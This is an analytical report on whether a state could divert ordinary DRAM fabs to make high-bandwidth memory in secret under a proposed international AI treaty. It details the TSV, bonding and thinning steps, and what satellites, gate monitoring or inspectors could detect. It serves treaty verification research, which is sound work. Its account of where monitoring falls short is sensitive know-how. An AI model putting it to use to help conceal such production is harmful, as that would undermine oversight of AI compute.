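# Converting ordinary DRAM factories to high-bandwidth memory: detection and speed under an AI treaty

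## High-bandwidth memory and the worry about ordinary memory factories

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a variety of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones, PCs and servers. Manufacturers stack HBM's memory chips on top of one another and place the stack right beside a processor. HBM supplies data far faster than the memory in a laptop, and most of the chips used to train and run large AI models depend on it. The three companies that make nearly all of the world's HBM are also the three largest makers of DRAM.

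Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements under which states would limit the training of AI models and track AI chips, and some of these proposals include monitoring of HBM plants. A state that wanted to cheat might then report a factory as an ordinary DRAM plant and make HBM there. Whether this would work depends on how much the two kinds of production have in common, what an inspector could see, and how fast a plant can switch from DRAM to HBM.

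### DRAM and the plants that make it

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) stores each bit in a cell, as electric charge on a tiny capacitor, and a transistor controls access to that charge. The charge leaks, so the chip has to read and rewrite every cell many times a second, which is why the memory is called "dynamic".

Production starts with a wafer, a silicon disc that is 300 mm across in modern memory plants. The factory, or fab, builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer, repeating the same design across the disc, and then cuts it into separate chips called dies. A wafer holds hundreds of dies or more, depending on their size. Some dies will not work, and the share that do is called the yield.

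A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Each new node shrinks the memory cell, so a wafer of the same size holds more bits. DRAM makers call their recent nodes 1a, 1b and 1c, from oldest to newest, and a plant running one of these nodes can make several products. Most of those products are commodity DRAM, which is general-purpose memory such as DDR5 for servers and PCs and LPDDR5X for phones. Industry standards fix how commodity DRAM behaves, so a customer can usually replace one maker's part with another's.

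### The HBM stack

An HBM stack consists of a base die, which handles traffic between the stack and the processor, and DRAM core dies on top of it, which hold the data. There are usually 8 or 12 core dies in a stack, and up to 16 in the newest generation, HBM4. Copper-filled holes through the silicon, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), carry signals and power between the dies. The stack sits next to the processor on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose fine wiring connects the two.

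A core die is 30 to 50 micrometres thick, according to TrendForce's *Breaking the Memory Wall* (2025), an explainer from a market-research firm's news service. The standards body JEDEC allows 775 micrometres for the whole HBM4 package, whether it has 12 levels or 16. Sixteen 50-micrometre dies alone would total 800 micrometres, so the tallest stacks need dies from the thin end of the range. Memory makers no longer always make the base die themselves. TrendForce describes SK Hynix working with TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer of processors, on HBM4, and Micron doing the same for the version after it.

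High-bandwidth memory moves data faster than ordinary memory mainly because it has more data connections. A memory's bandwidth, the amount of data it can move in a second, is the number of its connections times the speed of each one. A module of DDR4 (the commodity generation before DDR5) has 64 connections that run at up to 3.2 gigabits per second, which makes 25.6 gigabytes per second. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 connections that run at 8 gigabits per second or more, which makes about 2 terabytes per second, or eighty times as much. Each connection is only 2.5 times as fast, and the rest of the gain comes from having 32 times as many. Running that many wires across a circuit board would be impractical, so the stack has to sit beside the processor.

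AI accelerators, processors built for the large matrix multiplications in AI models, need high-bandwidth memory because computing power has grown much faster than memory bandwidth. According to TrendForce, the computing power of graphics processors grew 60,000-fold over 20 years, while DRAM bandwidth grew 100-fold. When memory cannot supply data fast enough, an accelerator sits idle. William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1994.

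HBM was used for video games before AI. SK Hynix, working with AMD, produced the first HBM chip in December 2013, and the first product to use it was an AMD gaming graphics processor in 2015, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). Nvidia put HBM in a data-centre chip the following year. Every major maker of AI chips, including Huawei, now uses it, and AI Frontiers estimates that HBM accounts for half of an AI chip's production cost.

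### Who makes it

SK Hynix took 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). (The shares sum to 101% because of rounding.) These shares can change a lot in a short time. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%.

DRAM as a whole has only slightly more major makers than HBM. In the third quarter of 2026 Samsung had 38% of DRAM revenue, SK Hynix 29%, Micron 21% and the Chinese maker ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) 9%, according to the Counterpoint figures in The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). That leaves about 3% for everyone else. A monitoring body that expanded its coverage from HBM makers to DRAM makers would therefore add few companies, but it would have to cover more plants and far more wafers.

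CXMT is also trying to become a significant HBM maker. In October 2026 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the plans, that the company would start limited production of HBM3E, the generation that currently accounts for most HBM revenue. Only 20% to 30% of its chips met specifications, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix.

Moving output from commodity DRAM to HBM is ordinary business for the established firms, and demand from the AI industry has led them to do it. AI Frontiers attributes much of the estimated 50% rise in DRAM prices in the last quarter of 2025 to AI demand for HBM. Under an agreement that tracks AI chips, the same shift would be a violation if the company or its government concealed it.

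### What an agreement would ask of memory makers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft of such an agreement. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants states to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human ability. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit the largest training runs and require every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators to be housed in declared, monitored facilities. That threshold is low, since 16 H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

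Article VI of the draft deals with production. Its purpose is to have every new AI chip under tracking from the factory until someone installs it in a declared facility, and to prevent unmonitored supply chains from forming. A technical body, the CTB, would coordinate the work. Four of its provisions bear on memory makers:

- Monitoring starts with fabrication, and the stages it covers are the fabrication of HBM, the fabrication of logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly.
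- Where tracking is not feasible, or nobody has put it in place, production of AI chips halts until the CTB declares the arrangements acceptable.
- When the owner of a monitored plant closes or repurposes it, the CTB oversees the process. If that goes satisfactorily, the monitoring requirement ends.
- The coalition's Executive Council may cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no state builds up the capacity for a quick dash after it leaves the agreement.

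How much of this applies to an ordinary DRAM plant depends on a definition that the drafters leave to a future annex. The CTB would monitor plants that it determines to be "producing or potentially producing AI chips and relevant hardware". Read narrowly, the phrase covers only DRAM plants that already make HBM. If "potentially" is read broadly, the article also covers every DRAM plant that could make HBM after some refitting, which is nearly the whole memory industry.

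The other provisions do little to settle the matter. The halt applies to the production of AI chips, so it does not affect a plant that reports making only DDR5. The rule on repurposing covers plants that are leaving AI work and does not address plants that are taking it up. It could even add to the worry, since a former HBM plant that switches to commodity DRAM under proper oversight is then no longer monitored but still has staff who know how to make HBM. The draft also restricts transfers between member states of equipment for making AI chips, but not of equipment for making other advanced chips, so a machine that can make both would need a ruling.

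Scher and colleagues note that some of the processes that make AI chips also make smartphone chips, but that the chips themselves "are easily differentiated", partly by the large amount of HBM on an AI chip. This difference between finished chips helps much less with a plant full of half-finished wafers. Scher and colleagues also consider a stricter alternative, a ban on all new AI chips, and point out that someone would still have to check that the remaining plants make only non-AI chips. Neither the article nor the notes on it mention DRAM plants.

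### What the verification literature makes of the few HBM makers

Researchers who write about verification mostly see the concentration of HBM production as an advantage. Scher and colleagues point out that two or three companies dominate HBM, and expect the AI chip supply chain to be relatively easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret. An earlier report from the same institute, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), recommends tracking chips in preference to hunting for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is "narrow and amenable to monitoring". In a more recent survey, *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) name SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the only producers of HBM and conclude that production monitoring is feasible. They argue that if monitoring failed, the coalition could stop production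 altogether because there are so few plants.

The advantage is real as long as HBM makers are few and known. If the owner of any DRAM plant could decide to start making HBM, the relevant count is the number of plants that could make it.

This literature mainly proposes searching for new fabs and inspecting known ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes using satellite images and heat signatures to find undeclared chip manufacturing. It also proposes that inspectors establish how many chips a known plant makes and whether they conform to the rules on advanced hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) makes the same distinction between finding new fabs and inspecting existing ones, and gives the example of a rule that an existing fab may make only authorised chip designs. Such a rule would forbid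 undeclared HBM in a DRAM plant, provided that the plant is under inspection and that an inspector can tell one design from another.

### Diversion and the secret factory

A state that wants to make memory without its treaty partners knowing can build a secret factory or use a declared one to make undeclared products. The second method is called diversion.

An intelligence agency can look for a secret fab's large new building, its heavy power use, and the hundreds of expensive machines it needs, many of which come from a handful of foreign suppliers. In a diversion, the building, machines and power supply already have a documented legitimate purpose, and only the product on some of the wafers changes.

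The argument that secret fabs are impractical therefore does not apply to diverted memory production. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips at present, because such plants are too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this obstacle to weaken as fewer chips become enough for a violation. A state that diverts memory production does not face the obstacle, because it already owns a large and complex plant whose existence its treaty partners have agreed to.

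### The argument

The worry about ordinary memory factories comes down to four premises:

1. Ordinary DRAM production lines can make HBM core dies.
2. Inspectors could not tell that a plant was doing so.
3. Even a small diverted share of a plant's output would matter.
4. The state could complete the switch before others could respond.

If all four hold, a state could evade an agreement that monitors only HBM plants by making a militarily or politically significant number of HBM stacks in ordinary DRAM plants.

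The first premise covers only core dies. A usable stack also needs a base die, TSVs and extensive assembly, so a state would have to find a place for those steps too, in the same plant or elsewhere. The second depends on how much access the inspectors have. A satellite and a guard who weighs lorries at the gate see less than an engineer who can walk the production floor with the plant's records, so the premise could be true for the satellite but false for the engineer. What counts as "small" in the third depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. A state that hides enough HBM for a cluster just above the draft's line of 16 H100s has broken the rules, but it has far less than it would need for a secret programme that could rival the largest AI companies.

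The fourth premise is true if the switching time, from the decision to change products until usable HBM stacks come out, is shorter than the combined time others need to detect the change and act on it. The second and fourth premises can therefore partly substitute for each other. Even a slow switch succeeds if inspectors never notice it, while a state that can switch fast enough may not care who notices and could convert its DRAM plants openly on the day it leaves the agreement. Open conversion is not diversion in the strict sense, but it is the sort of dash that the draft's cap on AI chip output is meant to prevent, and that cap does not limit the capacity of DRAM plants.

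Even if every premise is true, a hidden stockpile of HBM would help only a state that can also get processors and packaging past the monitors, because manufacturers make HBM separately from the processor and join the two in a later packaging step. Monitoring HBM production would also miss some accelerators, which don't use HBM and instead keep their data in memory on the processor itself or in commodity DRAM.

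## What turns a DRAM wafer into high-bandwidth memory

A wafer of HBM core dies goes through nearly all the same production process as a wafer of DDR5. Conventional DRAM takes about 700 process steps and HBM adds around 19, according to *HBM*, an article by Applied Materials, an American company that sells equipment for both. The added steps make the through-silicon vias and the tiny metal bumps that join one die to the next. Dicing, stacking, moulding and testing follow.

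The first premise, that ordinary DRAM lines can make HBM core dies, is therefore close to true. A plant that has only made DDR5 could do about 97% of the steps but would have to buy machines for the rest. Some of those remaining steps come before the wafer gets its metal wiring, so the plant can't finish its usual work and leave the HBM part to a packaging company.

### The steps that both products share

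A fab makes DRAM by repeating a few operations hundreds of times. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive layer, projects the pattern of a mask onto it (lithography), and then etches material away or deposits new material where the pattern allows. These operations build the transistors and capacitors of the memory cells, the surrounding circuits that read, write and refresh the cells, and the metal wiring on top.

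Most areas of this processing are similar for HBM DRAM and standard DRAM, according to Applied Materials' investor presentation *DRAM and Advanced Packaging Master Class* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that the same production lines make both.

Memory makers make HBM on the same process nodes as phone and graphics memory. According to Hsu (2025), in *Advancements in HBM Process Technology*, SK Hynix uses 1b for both HBM3E and HBM4, Samsung uses 1a for HBM3E and 1c for HBM4, and Micron uses 1-beta, its version of 1b, for both. *ISSCC 2026*, a review of a chip-design conference by Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026), reports that SK Hynix's first 1c products were LPDDR6, the next generation of phone memory, and GDDR7, which is used in gaming graphics cards. Hsu expects the company to use 1c for HBM4E, the generation after HBM4.

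A DRAM plant that is too old to make HBM4 may still be able to make the memory used in AI chips a few years ago. SK Hynix and Samsung made HBM2E on the 1y node and HBM3 on 1z, both older than 1a.

HBM is made on the same nodes as ordinary DRAM, so a manufacturer that struggles with a node will have the same trouble making HBM on it. Samsung skipped 1b and moved its HBM straight from 1a to 1c, where only about half of the dies worked in 2025, according to Ahmad and colleagues. Yields have since improved.

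### What changes in the design

An HBM die differs from a DDR5 die in size and layout, so it needs its own mask set, the patterned plates that print a chip design. Wafers for the two products therefore differ from the first lithography step onward, even though the machines are the same.

The largest difference is the number of data connections. In Hsu's comparison, a DDR5 chip has 4 and an HBM3E stack has 1,024. HBM4 doubles both the number of connections, to 2,048, and the number of independent channels they are split into, to 32. The core dies therefore need far more circuitry for moving data in and out, and room for the vias that carry the data down to the base die.

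The power layout changes too. A DDR5 die gets its power directly from its own package, but the upper dies in an HBM stack get theirs through all the dies below, and some voltage is lost on the way. Refreshing the cells draws a lot of power, so a weak supply can make a die fail even if every cell in it is good. According to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), SK Hynix addressed this in HBM3E by placing power vias all around the die instead of in two banks, as in earlier designs. This increased the number of power vias almost sixfold and cut the voltage loss on one of the die's supply lines by up to 75%. Each maker keeps its via layout secret, and Patel and colleagues think the layout is one of the main things that separate a good HBM product from a poor one.

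A maker can't turn a finished DDR5 wafer into HBM, because the dies have neither the connections nor the space for vias. So a state that wanted to divert production would have to commit wafers to HBM when they entered the line.

### Making the vias

All the HBM suppliers use the via-middle sequence, in which the fab makes the vias after the transistors and before the metal wiring. SK Hynix describes the order of work in an article on its packaging processes.

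The fab first lays down a hard mask, a tough patterned film that leaves only the via positions open. A plasma etcher then cuts a hole at each position. Each hole is about 5 micrometres wide and must be at least as deep as the finished die is thick, which is 30 to 50 micrometres, so it is up to ten times as deep as it is wide. The wafer is 775 micrometres thick at this point, so the holes go only a small fraction of the way through, and engineers call them "blind" vias. Lam Research, another American equipment maker, sells an etcher called Syndion for this step. It switches rapidly between cutting and coating, which keeps the walls smooth and straight as the hole deepens, as Alsop (2024) explains in *Making sure that AI and High Bandwidth Memory stack up*, an interview with one of Lam's managers.

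Next, deposition machines line the hole with an insulating oxide film that keeps the copper electrically separate from the silicon. They then add a layer that helps the next one stick, a tantalum layer that stops copper from seeping out, and a thin seed layer of copper to start the filling. If the liner doesn't cover the wall evenly all the way down, the plating step leaves voids, and a via with a void may not conduct.

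An electroplating machine fills each hole with copper from the bottom up. The plating also covers the surface of the wafer, so the fab polishes away everything above the holes by chemical-mechanical polishing (CMP). The fab then adds the metal wiring layers as it would on any DRAM wafer, but here they also connect to the tops of the vias.

Every DRAM plant already has etchers, deposition machines and polishers, but a plant that wanted to make HBM probably could not just reassign them, because the via work pushes them well outside their usual range. *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* (An and Zhao, 2026) notes that polishing in packaging involves thicker films, longer polishing times and tighter tolerances than in ordinary chip-making. Equipment companies sell separate models for it. An and Zhao work for one of those companies, Applied Materials, so they have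 a reason to stress the difference, but memory makers do buy the specialised machines. Alsop's interviewee says all the major memory makers use Lam's.

Nothing sits above the top die of each stack, so wafers for that die skip all of these via steps and need bumps on only one side.

### Bumps, carrier and grinding

After the wiring is finished, the wafer gets its front bumps, which are copper pillars capped with solder. The maker prints a thick pattern, plates copper and then solder into the openings, strips the pattern off and melts the solder briefly to even out its shape. Patel and colleagues point out that HBM wafers need bumps on both faces, so a plant that converts to HBM needs more bumping capacity as well as via tools. Makers use optical inspection machines to find defective bumps.

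The wafer is still 775 micrometres thick, and the vias reach only into its front layer. To expose them at the back, the maker grinds away nearly all of the silicon. HBM dies end up about 1/25 as thick as a standard DRAM wafer, according to Applied Materials, or around 31 micrometres. Silicon that thin bends and cracks easily.

The maker therefore glues the wafer, front side down, to a carrier, a second wafer that acts as a rigid backing. Ordinary packaging lines can mount their thinned wafers on tape stretched over a ring, but that doesn't work for HBM, because the back of the wafer still has to go through lithography, deposition and plating. The carrier has the shape of a wafer, so standard wafer machines can handle the pair. Before gluing, a rotating blade trims the front edge of the HBM wafer. Without trimming, grinding would leave a sharp rim that chips in later steps, and a crack from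 the rim can spread inwards and ruin the wafer.

Grinding stops before it reaches the copper vias, which vary slightly in depth. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Rise Of Thin Wafer Processing*, if an operator misjudges the depth, the wheel cuts into some vias, copper gets into the silicon and makes the circuits leak current, and the dirty wheel spreads copper onto the wafers that follow. Polishing then takes the surface down to just short of the vias, and a selective etch removes the silicon still covering them, leaving the copper ends protruding slightly.

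A deposition machine covers the back with an insulating film, at low temperature to avoid damaging the vias and memory cells underneath. The film also counteracts the stress that makes thin dies bow. Applied Materials has launched a machine to deposit this film for stacks of 12, 16 or more dies. Another round of polishing then exposes the copper ends again, and plating adds the back bumps or pads.

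Next, the maker removes the carrier with heat, a laser, chemicals or mechanical force, and cleans off the glue. SK Hynix calls this one of the more complex and critical steps because it can crack the wafer, deform the bumps or leave residue. The maker then mounts the wafer on tape and saws it into separate core dies.

According to Kawano, Wang and colleagues (2021) in *One-step TSV process development for 4-layer wafer stacked DRAM*, 3D stacking requires extra steps, including forming bumps on both sides, using a temporary carrier and slowly stacking the chips, and its cost limits where stacked DRAM can be used. These steps are also the least familiar to a company that has only made commodity DRAM.

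### Two ways to build the stack

SK Hynix builds its stacks on the base wafer before cutting it up. The base wafer stays on a carrier while a machine places good core dies on it, one above another. The company then covers the whole wafer with an epoxy moulding compound, removes the carrier, grinds the moulded wafer to its final thickness and cuts out the stacks. For HBM4, TSMC makes the base wafers on a logic process.

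The vias sit about 40 micrometres apart, so the machines that place the dies have to be very accurate. Patel and colleagues put the required alignment in single-digit micrometres or below. The top die is thicker than the others so that it can survive handling during later packaging.

The established HBM makers join the dies in two main ways, which differ in when the heat comes and what fills the gaps.

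Samsung and Micron use thermocompression with a non-conductive film (TC-NCF). The film is applied over the bumps before the wafer is cut into dies. The bonding machine then presses each die onto the stack at more than 300°C, so that the solder joins and the film fills the gap in one step. The pressure helps keep thin dies flat. However, the process stresses the dies, and it is slow because every layer needs a full cycle of heating and pressing.

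SK Hynix uses mass reflow with moulded underfill (MR-MUF). In the basic version, a machine places all the dies, and the maker then heats the stack once, below 300°C, to melt all the joints at once. Moulding compound fills the gaps and encases the stack in one step. This is faster, and Patel and colleagues say the moulding material carries heat away better than the film does. But thin dies can warp during the single heating, so for its 12-high stacks SK Hynix moved to an advanced version that gently presses each die at low temperature as it is placed, then melts all the joints together at the end.

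Sources partly disagree on how the two methods compare. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), live notes from a conference talk, credits the film method with high productivity and gives MR-MUF the advantage on warpage. But MR-MUF is probably the more productive method, since SK Hynix's own article and Hsu and Patel and colleagues all describe thermocompression as slow.

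Both routes rely on thermocompression bonders from a handful of suppliers. Until late 2024, all the bonders SK Hynix used came from one Korean company, Hanmi. When SK Hynix placed a large order with a competitor, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from the SK Hynix plants in early April 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that without the engineers, SK Hynix would have been unable to ship its main HBM products within months, if not weeks. The engineers returned after SK Hynix placed a small order with Hanmi. A state that diverted a DRAM plant would also need bonders and people who could keep them running.

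### Hybrid bonding

Hybrid bonding would join the dies without bumps. The maker would polish the two faces until the copper pads sit a few nanometres below the surrounding insulator, activate the surfaces with plasma, and press the dies together at room temperature. Heating them to above 200°C would then make the copper expand and fuse. Without bumps there is no gap between the dies, so the stack has room for more layers or thicker ones.

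The industry expected to need hybrid bonding for 16-high HBM4. JEDEC then raised the height limit from 720 to 775 micrometres, which gave the older methods enough room, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*. Space is still tight. Hsu puts the core dies of a 16-high HBM4 stack at 20 to 25 micrometres, with gaps of around 5 micrometres. Semiconductor Engineering expects mass adoption of hybrid bonding with HBM5 at the end of the decade, and SK Hynix presented it in August 2026 as the way to build stacks of 20 or more dies.

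Hybrid bonding, which joins dies without bumps, would also make HBM harder to produce. A speck of dust can spoil a joint, and the probes that test dies before stacking produce specks, so the maker has to re-polish the surface after each test. A company new to HBM would gain little from hybrid bonding, since stacks with bumps are cheaper and meet the present standard.

The method matters for the first premise mainly because ordinary DRAM may adopt something similar. Applied Materials expects makers to build the memory cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another, then bond the two. Ahmad and colleagues expect this kind of DRAM in the latter part of the decade. DRAM plants would then own hybrid-bonding equipment for ordinary products. The equipment would be somewhat different, because bonding two whole wafers is a different operation from placing single dies on a stack, but the gap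 between ordinary DRAM production and high-bandwidth memory production would narrow.

### How yield falls with height

A single bad joint can ruin a whole stack, so small failure rates compound. If each bond succeeds with probability *y* and a stack needs *n* bonds, a fraction *y*ⁿ of stacks survive. At 99% per bond, 93% of stacks survive the 7 bonds that join 8 core dies, and 90% survive the 11 bonds that join 12. The additional bond to the base die lowers these figures to 92% and 89%. (Patel and colleagues, who set out this calculation, print 92% and 87%; the second is slightly lower than their formula gives.) With 16 core dies and a base die, 85% survive.

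Less practised bonding gives much lower yields. At a 98% success rate per bond, 78% of 12-high stacks with their base dies come out good, and at 95% only 54% do. A defective die that slips through testing has the same effect as a bad bond. A failed 12-high stack wastes 12 core dies, most or all of them good, so makers test the wafers before stacking and test each finished stack again. A stack that passes is called a "known good stacked die" in the industry. The second test matters because the next step places the stack beside an expensive processor.

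The formula is a simplification, because defects that would be harmless in one layer can build up. A slight tilt, for example, may be acceptable at the third die but too much by the tenth. Patel and colleagues also think HBM makers lose more at the wafer stage than in bonding, largely because it is hard to get power up through the stack.

### The cost in area and wafers

Because of the extra circuits and vias, a wafer of HBM holds much less memory than a wafer of commodity DRAM. According to Patel and colleagues, SK Hynix's DDR4 stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre and its HBM3 stores 0.16. Both are made on the 1z node, so the node doesn't explain the difference. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so it would hold about 2.6 terabytes of the DDR4 or 1.4 terabytes of the HBM3, before any losses to defects or at the wafer's edge.

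Applied Materials attributes the extra area to the vias, each of which takes up as much area as 2,000 memory bits. But the holes alone can't account for all of it. SK Hynix's HBM4 has somewhat more than 20,000 vias, according to ServeTheHome, so they take up the area of around 40 million bits on a die that holds 24 billion. Most of the extra area probably goes to the clear space around the vias, the circuits for the data connections and the power wiring. Fast memory loses some density even without stacking. GDDR7 has no vias of this kind and is usually around 70% as dense as LPDDR5X.

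The gap looks smaller against DDR5. Wu (2024) reports in the TrendForce release *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* that HBM dies are 35% to 45% larger than DDR5 dies of the same capacity and process, and that HBM yield, including packaging, is 20% to 30% lower. If the yield figure is a relative reduction rather than a drop in percentage points, HBM needs about 1.7 to 2.1 times as many wafers as DDR5 for the same amount of working memory.

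Figures from 2026 are higher. Manish Bhatia, who runs Micron's global operations, said in May that HBM needs more than three times the wafer capacity per bit of conventional DRAM and that the ratio rises with each generation (Otto 2026, in *Micron*). Micron was then selling both HBM3E and HBM4. Bhatia gave one figure for both, but his statement implies that HBM4 needs more wafer capacity per bit than HBM3E. Applied Materials said in June that an HBM die can be twice the size of a standard one and that the industry needs 3 to 4 HBM wafers to produce as many bits as one standard wafer. Doubling the die size explains a ratio of 2, so the rest must come from failed dies and stacks and other losses.

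Some of the rise in the ratio since 2024 is probably real. TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* says that HBM4's extra data connections make the die larger. Taller stacks also lose more to bad joints. Newer nodes save area, but Samsung used the area it saved by moving to 1c to fit in HBM4's extra vias. However, Micron and Applied Materials benefit when investors believe that HBM uses a lot of wafers, since Micron sells scarce memory and Applied Materials sells machines to make more. A ratio of about 3 is a reasonable working figure for current products at an experienced maker, and a newcomer with poor yields would have a higher one.

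### TSV capacity

The industry measures HBM output by TSV capacity, the number of wafers a month that a maker can put through the TSV steps. It does so because, according to Patel and colleagues, these steps are the main thing a DRAM line has to add, and the tools for them are the main bottleneck in converting DRAM capacity to HBM.

Wu estimated that DRAM makers would have TSV capacity for about 250,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024, or 14% of total DRAM capacity. For the other 86%, makers had the lithography and cell technology but had not set up the TSV steps. Capacity has risen quickly since then. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2025) put SK Hynix alone at 150,000 wafers a month in October 2025. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Plans 50% HBM Capacity Surge in 2026, Spotlight on HBM4* (2025) cites a report by the Korean outlet ETNews that Samsung aims for about 250,000 by the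 end of 2026, as much as Wu estimated for the whole industry two years earlier.

A company can own advanced DRAM plants and still have relatively little HBM capacity. In March 2024, Micron was one of the three largest DRAM makers, but TrendForce forecast that it would have HBM capacity for only about 20,000 wafers a month that year, half of what the industry had expected. Samsung and SK Hynix had 120,000 to 130,000 each. Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production* gave the lack of TSV experience as the main reason for Micron's low capacity. Micron has since become a major HBM supplier, so a DRAM maker that starts behind can catch up.

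TSV capacity is only an approximate measure of output. The top die in a stack needs no vias, so a line that can put 110 wafers a month through the TSV steps can support 120 wafers of core dies for 12-high stacks. Base dies do need vias, and they use some of that capacity if the same company makes them. Stacking, a later stage, can also limit output, and TrendForce said in its 2025 analysis that expanding capacity for it was critical. Still, a state can't make HBM in quantity without TSV capacity, so that capacity is the most useful single number for judging whether a DRAM maker could divert production.

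### Where the work takes place

Chip companies divide their work into the front end (the wafer fab) and the back end (packaging and testing), which is often in a different building or at a different company. Hsu places via etching, copper filling and metal wiring in the front end, and carrier work, grinding and stacking in the back end. SK Hynix also puts the front bumps in packaging.

Amkor, a large contract packaging company, divides the work in the same way. According to its 2018 data sheet for TSV wafers used in other products, it receives wafers with the blind vias already in them, then does the carrier bonding, thinning, via exposure and back-side metal (Amkor, 2018). A company's internal organisation may not match this division. At SK Hynix, a group within the packaging and test division has been responsible for developing and running the TSV process, according to DIGITIMES, even though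 the vias are made during wafer fabrication.

The back-end steps can also run without DRAM. *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) describes HBM-like stacks built to test an X-ray inspection method, with plain silicon dies in place of memory and logic. The wafers were thinned to 50 micrometres on a carrier, an underfill film was laminated over the bumps, and the stand-in memory wafer was cut into dies, which were stacked by thermocompression. A few laboratory samples are far from volume production, but they show that a state could do the stacking away from the memory fab.

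Via production is harder to move out of the DRAM fab because it comes before the wiring. A wafer would have to leave the DRAM line half-finished, get its vias elsewhere, and return to a clean production line carrying copper. A diverting state would more likely install the via tools in the DRAM fab and send wafers with blind vias to another building for the remaining steps.

Some plants already have via tools for a legitimate product. According to Asia Business Daily's *Both Samsung and SK Hynix Say "Packaging Is Important"*, SK Hynix mass-produces 3DS memory, which uses TSVs to stack DRAM dies for high-capacity uses such as large server modules. A 3DS stack sits on an ordinary package substrate instead of a base wafer and doesn't have HBM's very wide interface, but its maker already knows how to etch and fill vias and thin the wafer to expose them. The first premise is already true of such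 a plant. It becomes true of a plant that makes only single-die DDR5 or LPDDR5X once the owner has installed via tools and found somewhere to do the thinning and stacking.

The table lists the steps in order. Locations are the usual ones, and individual companies vary.

| Step | Main tools | Usual location | Also used for commodity DRAM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors and capacitors | Lithography scanners, etchers, deposition machines | Wafer fab | Yes, on the same nodes but with a different mask set |
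| Etching the TSVs | Deep silicon etcher | Wafer fab | Only for 3DS |
| Lining and filling the TSVs | Deposition machines, copper plating, polisher | Wafer fab | Only for 3DS |
| Metal wiring | Deposition machines, etchers, polishers | Wafer fab | Yes, with a different layout |
| Wafer test | Probe testers | Between fab and packaging | Yes |
| Front bumps | Deposition, lithography, plating and stripping machines, optical inspection | Packaging building | In some packages |
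| Edge trimming and bonding to a carrier | Trimming blade, temporary bonder | Packaging building | Only for 3DS |
| Grinding | Grinder, polisher | Packaging building | Yes, but to a much greater final thickness |
| Exposing the TSVs and adding back bumps | Selective etcher, deposition machine, polisher, plating | Packaging building | Only for 3DS |
| Removing the carrier | Debonder, cleaning machine | Packaging building | Only for 3DS |
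| Dicing | Saw | Packaging building | Yes |
| Stacking | Thermocompression bonders, reflow ovens | Packaging building | Only for 3DS |
| Moulding | Moulding press | Packaging building | Yes, though not normally over stacks on a base wafer |
| Test of the finished stack | Memory testers | Packaging building | Yes, on ordinary packages |

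## What inspectors could see

The second premise is that inspectors could not tell that an ordinary memory plant was making HBM. Whether this is true depends on how close they can get. Ordinary DRAM and HBM production look almost identical from orbit or from the factory gate. On the clean-room floor, an inspector would notice the extra machines used for HBM, but some plants have a legitimate use for them. An inspector who can take a wafer off the line and examine it under a microscope can usually tell the same day whether the plant is making HBM.

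Many proposed agreements would not give inspectors that much access. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification. Six include satellite surveillance and six include tracking of chip production, but only three include inspections of chip fabs. The comparison covers only technical feasibility, not sovereignty or commercial interests, which are the likely sources of resistance to fab inspections.

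### Satellite images

A large memory fab is easy to find. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for reliably detecting data centres by satellite at about 10 megawatts, and a large fab uses many times that. It is much harder to tell from above what the fab makes. The extra steps for HBM all take place indoors on machines of ordinary size, so converting a fab would not noticeably change a photograph of its roof or an infrared image of its cooling equipment.

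Satellites are more useful for spotting a plant that shuts down or expands. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has stopped working. Images would also reveal new buildings, which often accompany extra HBM capacity. SK hynix chose to build its M15X fab next to its older M15 fab in Cheongju, South Korea, because M15 had been expanding its TSV capability. But memory makers also build to make more commodity DRAM, so a new building is only a reason to investigate further.

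M15 also shows that a plant's published purpose is not a reliable guide to the equipment inside. SK hynix lists M15 as a site for NAND flash, the memory that stores files in phones and solid-state drives. Yet the Korean news agency Yonhap, cited by TrendForce, reported that the company had already installed TSV equipment there. SK hynix was not hiding the equipment, but an observer who sorted plants by their stated product would have ruled out M15. An agreement that covered only DRAM fabs would miss such plants too.

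### Shipments, power and deliveries

Monitoring from the gate has a precedent in the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors at former missile plants could weigh and scan departing vehicles but could not look inside the trucks or enter the sites.

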